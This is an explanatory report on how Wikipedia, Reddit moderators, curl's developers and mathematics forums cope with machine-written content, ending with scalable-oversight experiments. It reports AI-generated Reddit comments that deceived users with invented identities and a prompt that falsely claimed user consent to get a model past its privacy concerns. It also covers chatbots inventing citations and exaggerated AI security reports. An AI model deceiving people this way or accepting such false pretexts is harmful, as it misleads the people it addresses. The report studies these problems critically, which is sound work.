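A citation can pass all these checks and still be worthless because its source is machine-written. The French news outlet Next has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that are largely machine-written. LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026) reported in November that Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them.

Suppose a chatbot invents the year a museum opened, one of these sites publishes it, and an editor cites the page in good faith. A reader who opens the source will find a real page about the right museum, with the same year as Wikipedia. Comparing the two texts works only if someone competent has checked the source's facts, and nobody has done that for this page.

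The reader has to judge the site instead, which is difficult when it looks like any local newspaper. But one person's judgement of a site can cover many citations. The 2,187 sites are cited about 14 times each on average, so a shared list would let editors find all 30,000 references without reading them one at a time. Truong (2026) announced in *IA et faux médias* that Next and Wikimédia France, an association that supports Wikipedia, were working together on a moderation tool aimed at such sites.

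## Reddit's volunteer moderators and the experiment on r/changemyview

Most comments on Reddit cite no sources, so its moderators usually can't check a claim against a cited source as Wikipedia's editors do. They have to judge the comment and the account that posted it. In 2023, moderators from several forums told researchers how they recognised machine-written text. In 2025, the moderators of one of those forums, r/changemyview, learned that dozens of machine-run accounts had been arguing with its members for months.

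### Interviews with fifteen moderators

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed 15 volunteer moderators during the summer of 2023. Together, the moderators oversaw more than 100 subreddits. To recruit them, the researchers went through subreddits from the largest down, looking for rules that restricted AI, and wrote to the moderators of 60. They also advertised on social media and asked participants to pass on the invitation. Because the researchers sought out communities that restrict AI, the interviews can't show how common objections to machine-written text are on Reddit.

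The moderators had three kinds of concern, and most had more than one. Nine complained that AI-written text was vague, repetitive, off-topic or wrong. Ten worried about how AI would affect relations between members. On the subreddit r/WritingPrompts, people write short stories to practise, and someone who pastes in a chatbot's story gets no practice, however good the story is. Eight moderators expected AI to make spam, harassment and deception harder to control. On r/CryptoCurrency, promoters had used it to write posts that looked like a member's independent research into a coin.

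The same forum had at first allowed partly machine-written posts if the poster said so. Many posters didn't, and members voted for a ban. Server Fault's citation rule also depends on posters being honest about what a machine wrote.

Twelve moderators looked for certain wording or ways of organising a post. Lloyd and colleagues left the exact signs out of their paper so that posters couldn't learn to avoid them. Six moderators checked the account's history for signs such as a sudden change in writing style, and four noticed when a post didn't sound like others on their forum.

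Another four moderators treated false statements as a sign of machine writing. One, from the art forum r/museum, would be suspicious of a 16th-century French painter nobody had heard of. These moderators used mistakes to decide who had written a post, whereas Stack Overflow's moderators had banned machine-written answers partly to avoid checking whether each one was right. Only someone who knows the subject can spot the mistakes, and the method works less well as models make fewer of them. People also make mistakes, so it can lead to false accusations.

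Six moderators pasted suspicious posts into detectors, though they generally didn't trust the results. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts had tested a detector that flagged every poem as machine-written.

Three moderators said AI had added to their workload. Moderators on r/AskHistorians had to read a suspicious answer all the way through, which took far longer than it took the user to paste it in. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive said they sometimes watched an account for a while before banning it, because they didn't want to punish someone who hadn't used a chatbot.

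Most of the moderators were confident in their methods, and seven thought people posted less machine-written text once there was a rule against it. But a moderator of r/news, who removed the obvious cases, thought "there has to be a lot that we're missing".

### Experts and beginners

r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive both answer questions, but their readers get very different amounts of protection from wrong answers. On r/AskHistorians, the moderators include trained historians, and they remove answers that lack depth or can't be backed up with sources. r/explainlikeimfive is for people who want a simple explanation of something they don't understand. It had more than 22 million subscribers in 2023, compared with 1.8 million for r/AskHistorians.

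One r/AskHistorians moderator called ChatGPT's answers "truthy-seeming", because they often included invented citations that made them look well researched. A historian who knows the literature on a subject may notice at once that a cited book doesn't exist. Other readers can at least search for the title.

An explanation for beginners often has no citations, and its simplicity can hide a mistake. According to a popular explanation of flight, air passing over the curved top of a wing has farther to travel, so it speeds up to meet the air from below at the back edge. A beginner can easily follow this, but won't know that the two streams don't arrive together. People repeated this mistake long before ChatGPT, so its presence in a post doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote it. Even an expert has to decide whether a statement on r/explainlikeimfive is wrong or just simplified, since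 every good answer there leaves something out.

Lloyd and colleagues list concern as high for both r/explainlikeimfive moderators and medium for both r/AskHistorians moderators. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference makes sense if moderators worry more when their readers can't help find mistakes.

An r/AskHistorians moderator would accept an answer that an expert wrote in German and translated with ChatGPT, because the knowledge was the expert's own. An r/explainlikeimfive moderator, by contrast, objected even to accurate machine-written answers, since the forum exists for people to explain things in their own words and readers can already use Google or Wikipedia.

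### How many subreddits have rules on AI

Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, measured how common such rules were by comparing the published rules of 227,737 English-language subreddits in July 2023 and November 2024. They used a language model to find rules about AI, and its classifications closely matched a person's on a test sample.

| | With AI rules, July 2023 | With AI rules, November 2024 |
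|---|---|---|
| All 227,737 subreddits | 1,348 (0.6%) | 2,808 (1.2%) |
| Largest 1% (2,278 subreddits) | 192 (8.4%) | 390 (17.1%) |

The number of subreddits with AI rules doubled in the 16 months to November 2024, the date of the latest available count. The overall percentage of subreddits with AI rules is low partly because fewer than a third had published any rules.

Forums where people share pictures were the most likely to have rules on AI. In a larger sample of subreddits with published rules, celebrity forums made up 18% of those with an AI rule and 4% of those without one. For art forums, the figures were 13% and 2%. Question-and-answer forums were about equally common in both groups, and support forums were less common among those with AI rules.

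Moderators of r/explainlikeimfive and r/AskHistorians worried about plausible wrong answers, but fewer than 1% of the 4,458 AI rules that Lloyd and colleagues found on Reddit mentioned inaccuracy. The rules often gave no reason, and those that did mostly cited low quality, inauthenticity or lack of effort. More than half of the rules concerned images or art, and only 7% specifically mentioned text.

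A forum without a rule on AI doesn't necessarily welcome it. According to Lloyd and colleagues, communities usually write rules after an incident, so a forum may have none because its members already agree about AI or because nobody has noticed the machine-written posts.

### Moderators disagree about other rules too

Moderators often overrule each other in cases that have nothing to do with AI. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied the public logs of 24 subreddits, which recorded 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove a post or comment, and left out everything after ChatGPT's release. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning that different moderators, human or automatic, had made opposite decisions about it.

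In 87% of the disputes, a program acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore a comment the program had removed.

The paper's figures for disputes between people are hard to reconcile. In one breakdown, 54% of the decisions in disputed cases, or about 7% of all decisions, belonged to cases with only human moderators. In another, only 8% of disputes began and ended with a human decision, which would be about 1% of all decisions. The rate of recorded disagreement between people is therefore probably between 1% and 7%.

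The true rate of disagreement could be much higher, because the log records a dispute only when a second moderator reviews the case and acts. A removal that nobody reviews counts as undisputed, even if every other moderator would have kept the comment.

Trolling made up about 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Alipour and colleagues suggest that moderators disagree more when they can't tell what a comment's author intended. Moderators who suspect AI use face a similar difficulty, since a person or a model could have written the same words. Some disagreement about these cases is therefore normal, and a dispute rate of one in 20 wouldn't show that they were unusually hard. The comparison is rough, though, because most of the 24 subreddits were political or controversial forums that had chosen to publish their logs.

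Agreement isn't proof of accuracy either, since two moderators who have learned the same tells can make the same mistakes.

### The covert experiment

On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view changes can award the persuasive commenter a "delta". The forum had almost 4 million members and banned undisclosed AI-generated comments. Lloyd and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators in 2023, including two from this forum, and list both moderators' level of concern as low. One of the two expected AI to make trolling easier but thought trolls on the forum weren't hard to spot.

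From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted machine-written comments on r/changemyview. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unpublished draft, describes the process. For each suitable post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, and another model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply for harmful content, and one of the team's accounts posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the original post. The team used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

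The team randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received guesses about its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In the third, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments over four months. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses a released archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, though it also mentions 34 accounts in the experiment as a whole. The experimenters' own draft, written before the experiment ended, reports comments on 1,061 posts.

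Many of the accounts used invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43% of the archived comments claimed an identity, such as a profession or ethnic group, and that 65% appealed to personal experience. They used a language model to label the comments and found no systematic errors when they checked 100 of its identity labels.

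A statement such as "I work at a shelter, and I have seen this argument hurt people" is false if no such person exists. Readers can't check it by running code or opening a source. They can only decide whether to believe the commenter, so whether personal testimony is correct depends partly on who wrote it.

Replies based on the post alone won deltas 17% of the time and personalised ones 18%, compared with 3% for direct replies by people. Replies from the model trained on the forum's successful comments won deltas 9% of the time. The team left out posts that were later deleted, which reduced its sample to 478. The one-point difference between personalised replies and those based on the post alone could easily be chance, so there is no good evidence that profiling people made the comments more persuasive.

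These figures probably somewhat overstate how persuasive the machines were compared with people, because the human average includes hasty one-line replies, while each machine reply was chosen from 16 drafts. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, also criticise the team for not accounting for trolls, deleted posts or possible bots among the people it persuaded. A delta shows only that the original poster found an argument convincing, and the team didn't report whether the arguments were sound or the facts in them were true.

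### Did anyone notice?

According to the team's draft, no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. The moderators found out on 17 March 2025, when the researchers told them.

The lack of public complaints doesn't prove that nobody was suspicious. The forum's rules discourage members from accusing each other of arguing in bad faith and ask them to message the moderators instead. Some members may also have had doubts and stopped replying. Still, the moderators evidently didn't discover the experiment before it ended.

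Reddit's own systems did better. The company's chief legal officer said it had detected many of the fake accounts, and Alpert and Adams report that it removed 21 of the 34. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers' message mentioned 13 accounts, the number left after those removals. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Reddit removed the 21 before the researchers came forward. It may have caught them through technical clues that moderators can't see, without recognising any of the comments as machine-written.

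The experiment avoided several signs that moderators rely on, such as long comments posted faster than a person could write them. Its 1,783 comments were spread over 34 accounts and four months, so the average account posted less than once every two days. The archived comments were also spread over 1,515 discussions, so readers would rarely have seen two of them together.

The comments look much less natural together than they do individually. Jaidka and Ahmed found that nearly all of them appealed to some authority, such as a study, a law or the writer's own experience, while earlier research found that most human-written arguments on the forum did not. Half of the comments were between 200 and 256 words long. A moderator who read fifty of them in a row might have become suspicious, but no one would suspect a single well-organised comment of 226 words.

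The five experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study did far better, but they knew that many of the articles they were reading were machine-written, whereas members of r/changemyview had come to debate other topics.

### Objections and consequences

The moderators told their members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule but said the subject was important enough to justify it. They said the study wouldn't have worked if they had disclosed their use of AI, and that they had checked every comment for harm.

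Critics mainly objected that nobody had agreed to take part. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sara Gilbert, who researches online communities at Cornell University, doubted that the forum could serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

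A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone.

The moderators, quoted by Search Engine Journal, said that the university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again. In one instruction, the team falsely told a model that the users had given informed consent, so that it would disregard privacy concerns.

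The university at first defended the project, telling the moderators that the study had produced important insights at minimal risk, although it had formally warned the lead researcher. It later told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and follow the forum's rules, but that this advice wasn't legally binding. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers decided not to publish their results, and the university announced an investigation and stricter future reviews. Reddit banned the accounts and said it was preparing formal legal demands. It also improved its automated detection, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

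### Estimating how much moderators miss

Without the researchers' admission, any study based on moderators' removals would probably have counted these comments as human-written, and the moderators couldn't have mentioned them in an interview. Moderators can learn about a false accusation when the writer complains, but someone who passes off a chatbot's comment as their own has no reason to tell them. Moderators may therefore become more confident in their methods even if they miss most of the machine-written text.

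A fall in removals is as hard to interpret as the fall in flagged pages on Wikipedia, because moderators may be catching a smaller share of the machine-written comments. Some of the seven moderators who noticed a decline in 2023 may have been right, but they couldn't tell from experience whether there were fewer machine-written posts or whether the posts had become harder to detect.

One way to estimate the missing cases is to compare two independent searches. If moderators find *a* machine-written comments, a detector finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the estimated total is

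*a* × *b* / *c*

assuming that neither search flags human-written comments. But the method fails if both searches miss the same kind of text. Imagine 100 careless comments and 400 well-disguised ones. The moderators and the detector each find 50 of the careless ones, with 25 in common, and none of the others. The formula gives 100, which is only a fifth of the true total.

Researchers can also run detectors on a large sample of comments, including those that nobody reported. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for 223,775 comments from 149 subreddits. It found no sign that machine-written comments had increased more in information-seeking forums than in the comparison forums. One detector's estimate was 5.7% lower in the information-seeking forums relative to the others.

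This is mildly reassuring for forums like r/explainlikeimfive, but it doesn't show that their answers are mostly human-written. If machine-written comments had increased equally in both groups, the comparison would show no difference. That detector also reliably recognised only GPT-4o's comments, so it may have missed a rise in text from other models.

The Zurich team knew which comments were machine-written because it had planted them, so its experiment gives a direct measure of what people miss. But one team produced all 1,783 comments with the same careful method, so they weren't independent tests. Moderators might catch far more comments from someone who pastes in a chatbot's first reply, and fewer from someone using a 2026 model.

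A forum could run such a test with its members' consent, for example by announcing that some comments over the next three months would be machine-written and identifying them afterwards. The volunteers who tested themselves on a copy of a question-and-answer site in 2023 did something similar. Members who know about the test will read more suspiciously than usual, so the results would probably underestimate how many machine-written comments they normally miss.

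## Expert communities: curl's security reports and mathematics forums

curl is a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Unlike members of r/changemyview, who had no way to test a stranger's life story, curl's developers can test almost anything people tell them about their program, because they know its code and can run it. Its security team of seven experienced developers still found false reports so exhausting that curl stopped paying for security reports in January 2026.

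### A false report, step by step

curl started its "bug bounty" in April 2019. It paid people who reported real vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. A minor one earned about $500 and a serious one almost $5,000. Most people sent their reports through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes.

On 28 December 2023, a HackerOne user reported a buffer overflow in curl. A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies text into a space in memory that is too small for it, and the excess overwrites whatever comes next. An attacker who controls the text can sometimes use this to run their own code. The report, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* by hackers_ (2024), pointed to a line that used `strcpy`, which copies text without checking whether it fits. According to the report, an attacker could supply an overlong "nonce" (a random value used once)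 when curl opened a WebSocket connection. The report also proposed a fix.

Much of this was correct. The line existed, `strcpy` is notorious for causing overflows, and the proposed fix was a common one. But an attacker could not supply the nonce, because curl makes it from 16 random bytes. Curl encodes these as 24 characters of text and adds a zero byte to mark the end, so the nonce takes up 25 bytes of a 40-byte buffer. Just before copying it, curl also checks that it fits, and stops if it doesn't.

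In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024), Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, describes handling a security report that looked better than most first reports from strangers. Nineteen minutes after acknowledging it, he had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked the reporter where it was, received several answers with invented details, and closed the report that afternoon. Checking the report took more work than making it, because Stenberg had to rule out every way that the line the reporter named could go wrong.

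Someone made nearly the same claim in October 2025 with help from AI. That report quoted the length check and correctly calculated that the text took up 25 of the 40 bytes, but still rated the flaw as highly severe. It included a small demonstration server that printed "VULNERABILITY TRIGGERED!" whenever curl sent it an ordinary nonce.

Two months later, curl banned `strcpy` from its code and replaced it with a function that checks the available space as it copies. But in *no strcpy either*, Stenberg (2025) expected no overall drop in false reports, because chatbots would make up reports about something else.

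Other false reports were more elaborate. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* by evilginx (2025) included a modified server, instructions for a debugger and a crash message under the heading "Expected Output". Harry Sintonen, who had earned more from curl's bounty than anyone else, pointed out that the code it modified and the functions it named didn't exist. When challenged, the reporter referred to other versions of the software, which were also invented. An expert could find these problems, but only by looking up one detail after another.

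Sintonen believed that some organisations had paid the same user for similar reports because a bounty costs less than hiring an expert to investigate. That is a guess about their motives, but paying would make sense for an organisation with nobody able to judge the report.

### The cost of refuting them

| Period | Reports received | Share that were real vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | about 6 a month | 15% |
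| 2025 | about 2 a week by July | under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | more than 1 a day by May | 15–16% |

Most security reports to curl were already wrong before 2025. About 65% of the first 477 identified neither a vulnerability nor an ordinary bug. The team could usually dismiss these in a few minutes, but the well-written false reports of 2025 took much longer.

In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Eight reports had arrived in the previous week. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so one difficult report could take up all their time for that week. His later post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* announced the programme's closure.

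At the minimum of 1.5 hours per report, the team would spend about 10 hours for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports are valid, and 30 hours when 5% are. The 30-hour figure is probably too low for 2025, since it assumes every report took the minimum time.

The team tried several ways to discourage false reports. From May 2025, reporters had to say whether they used AI, and those who did could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood their own report. Stenberg also began immediately banning people who submitted reports he considered AI slop. In December, he posted as bagder that he had asked reporters to be brief and not to use AI to produce "hundreds of lines that will exhaust us to death". HackerOne already lowered a user's reputation when curl rejected a report, but a banned or discredited user could open a new account the following week.

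### Real bugs found with AI

When curl introduced the disclosure question, Stenberg had never seen a valid report made with AI. The first one came that August, from Google's Big Sleep team. In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, which he had found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath. Stenberg was amazed by the quality of some of the findings.

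The list led to about 50 fixes. Roughly three in four items did not result in a change, some because they were false alarms and many because they were too minor to bother with. The developers were still glad to have the list, and Rogers sent them about 200 more suggestions over the next few weeks.

Rogers' items were much easier to check than the false reports. One was a mistake, more than a decade old, in code that handles a message during login. If the message isn't exactly four bytes long, the code returns early at line 207 of the file and never reaches line 215, which frees the memory it was using. A malicious server could make curl waste a little more memory with each attempt. A developer can confirm this by reading eleven lines.

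The people using the tools also mattered. Rogers kept in contact with the developers. Engineers at Aisle, a company with its own AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, wrote several dozen changes to curl, and by late 2026 they had found 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual. But many of those who sent false reports seem to have trusted a chatbot's output and forwarded it. Stenberg suggested in his 2024 post that even a tiny amount of intelligent human checking would make such tools far more useful.

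In September 2026, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported the most serious flaw. curl could keep using memory after releasing it, which might let a malicious server run its own code. The attack needs an upload of roughly the right size and a precise sequence of memory operations, so a written explanation alone would have been hard to assess. But Tong's report included a package that reproduced the whole problem, and the team confirmed it within hours.

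Reports from experts' tools can also be exaggerated. In May 2026, curl received a scan by Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg (2026), in a post published alongside his *curl up 2026 summary*, the security team spent several hours on them and found one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug, and three descriptions of behaviour that was already documented. The scan also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, describes a list of 22 issues from an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, one of which had been confirmed as a vulnerability by then.

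### After the bounty

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg hoped this would remove the incentive to make things up. He suspected that money was part of the reason why curl received so many bad reports, but other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, hadn't seen a similar increase.

Ending the bounty didn't seem to drive good researchers away. Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* that no reporter had complained about the lack of a reward. curl had moved its reporting to GitHub, but returned to HackerOne in March without the payments. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that report volume had doubled compared with 2025, the share of valid reports had recovered, and almost every report now involved AI.

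Better tools are probably the main reason for the improvement. When asked what curl had done to bring it about, bagder (2026) replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". curl had in fact abolished its rewards just before, which may well have put off some careless reporters, but that can't explain why the number of reports doubled. Other projects saw the same change. Willy Tarreau (2026) wrote that the Linux kernel's security list had gone from about 10 reports a week to between 5 and 10 a day, most of them now correct.

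### Too many correct reports

Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that false reports had practically disappeared by late 2026. The developers were still more overworked than before, because real vulnerabilities take more work. They can close a false report once they've refuted it, but a real vulnerability needs a fix, an investigation of when the mistake was introduced and a public advisory. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, more than the 73 from the bounty's first five and a half years.

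In July, the curl team accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg, who later wrote *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The developers rested and worked on features they had been neglecting. Nobody knew of any attack resulting from the pause, though one might take longer than a month to come to light.

Since 26 October, people have had to report minor and moderate vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Attackers can also read these reports, which may give them a little longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The team accepted that risk because it needed help. It still handles serious vulnerabilities privately.

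Ten days later, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had signed up for sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The service correctly found something that needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases, but it labeled them all vulnerabilities. Following the advice in the completely wrong finding would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

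Some of the disagreement is about standards. The curl project has become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability, because AI tools keep finding strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. A working demonstration proves that such a combination makes curl misbehave, but someone who knows how people use curl still has to decide whether the misbehavior could harm anyone.

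### MathOverflow's rule

MathOverflow, the Stack Exchange site for research mathematicians, has a rule against machine-generated mathematical content. The main argument for such a rule, as for Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers, is that checking the content takes too much work. Checking can be even harder in mathematics, because a reader often can't test a general claim by trying examples. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, which might persuade a reader that it always does, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

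One false step can invalidate a proof. If the first 19 steps of an argument are correct and the 20th is false, a reader who checks half of the 20 steps at random has an even chance of missing the error. Mathematicians also routinely leave out steps they consider obvious. A model can imitate this style, and the reader then has to work out whether the missing step is easy or impossible.

This argument was stronger when models were bad at mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. A ban on all machine-generated mathematics now excludes some of the best new work in the field.

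Defenders of the rule can reply that the success of a company's internal system after days of work is little evidence about the quality of a chatbot's first answer, pasted in by someone who can't follow it. People may also come to MathOverflow for what a specialist knows about a problem, such as which approaches have already failed.

Opponents can answer that some machine-generated results are very easy to check. In July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample, which was found by AI, was extremely quick to verify. The conjecture is that certain maps built from polynomials can always be reversed by another polynomial map. Whoever finds a counterexample, others can check it by expanding a determinant to confirm that the map meets the conditions, and then confirming that it sends two different points to the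 same place.

The rule could therefore make an exception for answers that can be checked quickly and conclusively. This exception would cover counterexamples and computer-checked proofs, but not a ten-page argument in ordinary prose.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

A proof checker such as Lean requires an author to write both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The program then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier results. It rejects the proof if any step fails, and it doesn't accept "it is easy to see" as a justification. An expert who trusts the program doesn't have to read the proof to know that it is valid, though they should check that the author hasn't added any unproved assumptions.

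Formal proofs used to take specialists so long that a forum could hardly have demanded them, but AI has made writing them much faster. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), by the company Axiom Math, dozens of AI agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents exposed errors, most of them minor, that human reviewers of the published arguments had missed.

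The program can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. But if the author accidentally uses natural numbers, Lean drops the remainder from each division, so 1/2, 1/3 and all the later terms become 0. Lean will then accept a valid proof that the sum never exceeds 1, because the sum in the formal statement is 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 and so on.

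A mathematician has to catch this by reading the statement and its definitions. That is usually far less work than reading the proof, but the statement of a modern theorem can rest on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in one of them can make the theorem trivial. A non-expert who sees that Lean accepted the proof can't tell whether the definitions contain such a mistake.

Lean also doesn't test whether a theorem is interesting or show why it is true. It will accept a million true statements about the remainders of particular numbers, just as a working demonstration can prove that an absurd combination of curl's settings causes a bug. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes that Lean has certified the AI-found proof of this conjecture about quantum computing, and that human experts have also gone through the proof and understood it. Lean's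 certificate showed that the proof was valid, and by reading the proof, the experts could learn why the conjecture holds.

### Making submitters do more of the work

Communities can ask for something that makes a submission cheaper to check, or for something that makes a careless submission more expensive to send.

| Requirement | What reviewers gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Working demonstration or formal proof | Direct evidence that the claim is true | Doesn't show whether it matters |
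| Deposit | Fewer submissions from people who expect to be wrong | Puts off honest people too |
| Reputation | A record of earlier work | Easy to escape with a new account |
| Submission limit | Fewer submissions per person | Needs reliable identities |
| Video explanation | Evidence that the author understands the work | A clear explanation can still be wrong |

Working demonstrations seem to be the most useful evidence for software. Stenberg says they used to be one of the hardest parts of a report, but AI tools now often produce good ones after "just a prompt or two". Unlike good prose, a demonstration is still valuable as evidence when it is this easy to produce, because the reviewer can run it. But it has to affect an unmodified copy of the program. The server that displayed a message saying a vulnerability had been triggered would have fooled anyone who only read its output.

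curl can automate some of this for proposed code changes. About 200 automatic jobs build and test each one, and no developer has to look at it until they pass. Stenberg thinks this is why low-quality code contributions had not become a problem for curl by January 2026, when false vulnerability reports had. No such set of tests exists for a claim that something is a vulnerability.

A deposit works best when there is a bounty. Suppose a careless reporter has a 1% chance of earning $500 and otherwise loses the deposit. With a $1 deposit, which several readers of Stenberg's 2024 post suggested, the reporter still gains about $4 per report on average. With a $10 deposit, the reporter loses almost $5 on average, while a researcher who is right half the time gains $245. Without a bounty, however, the same researcher loses an average of $5 per report, so a deposit would mainly punish people for helping.

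Stenberg rejected deposits for practical reasons as well. International payments and refunds create extra work, and some people with real findings could not or would not pay. Refunds would also lead to arguments, because most real bugs reported as vulnerabilities don't qualify as vulnerabilities under curl's current standards, and the people who reported them would presumably still want their money back.

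Screening contributors by reputation takes no effort to set up, but it can miss false reports. The user who reported a nonexistent WebSocket overflow in curl had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Screening works better when people can't easily replace their identity, as in academic research, where researchers publish under their own names.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

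The limit of five submissions per author has not kept the total down. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions, while the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. The total might have been higher without the limit, but the limit does little if most of the increase comes from people who submit one or two.

A chatbot can write the script for the video, but the author still has to present it under their own name to colleagues who may later ask questions. A reviewer can watch for a few minutes and notice that the author never explains the central idea, without first reading 50 pages. But the video mostly tests the author rather than the proof. Someone who understands a flawed proof very well can give an excellent talk about it, and a shy author with a correct proof may do badly.

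## Controlled experiments with non-expert judges

The communities could rarely count the wrong answers they missed, because they had no list of correct answers to check against. Experimenters can choose questions whose answers they know, show people a model's answers and count how many of the wrong ones those people accept. Kabir and colleagues did this with 12 programmers. Other researchers have used larger groups. They have also tested whether training a model on people's judgements makes its mistakes harder to catch, and whether a second model can help people catch them.

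### Sandwiching

A realistic test of supervision needs a model that knows more than its supervisors, but someone must still be able to grade the result. In sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021, the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts then grade those answers. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a chatbot, and doctors would then grade it. Readers of r/explainlikeimfive are in much the same position as the non-experts, except that an expert may never grade the answers they read.

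Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. They used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts to grade anything. Some were exam questions on specialised subjects, and others were about short stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to consult. Participants could ask a chatbot anything.

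| | Exam questions answered correctly | Story questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The experiment's results come from only four people for each set of questions, after Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth from each set for doing better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which real supervisors don't. They were still overconfident. When their combined vote on an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

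Participants described some sensible ways of checking the model. They asked it about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, and asked for quotations they could look up in the story. But a much simpler strategy that involves no checking would explain the exam results. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the rest. They then get 57% right on their own. If they copy the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right 57% of the time, they get 75% right, which matches the measured result.

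Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found some support for this explanation. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They may have asked more about harder questions, but most of the success evidently didn't come from long conversations. Copying the model only when you don't know the answer also stops helping once the model knows everything you know.

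### Looking things up and becoming more wrong

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew the AI was usually but not always right. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had originally answered three of the four correctly. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers.

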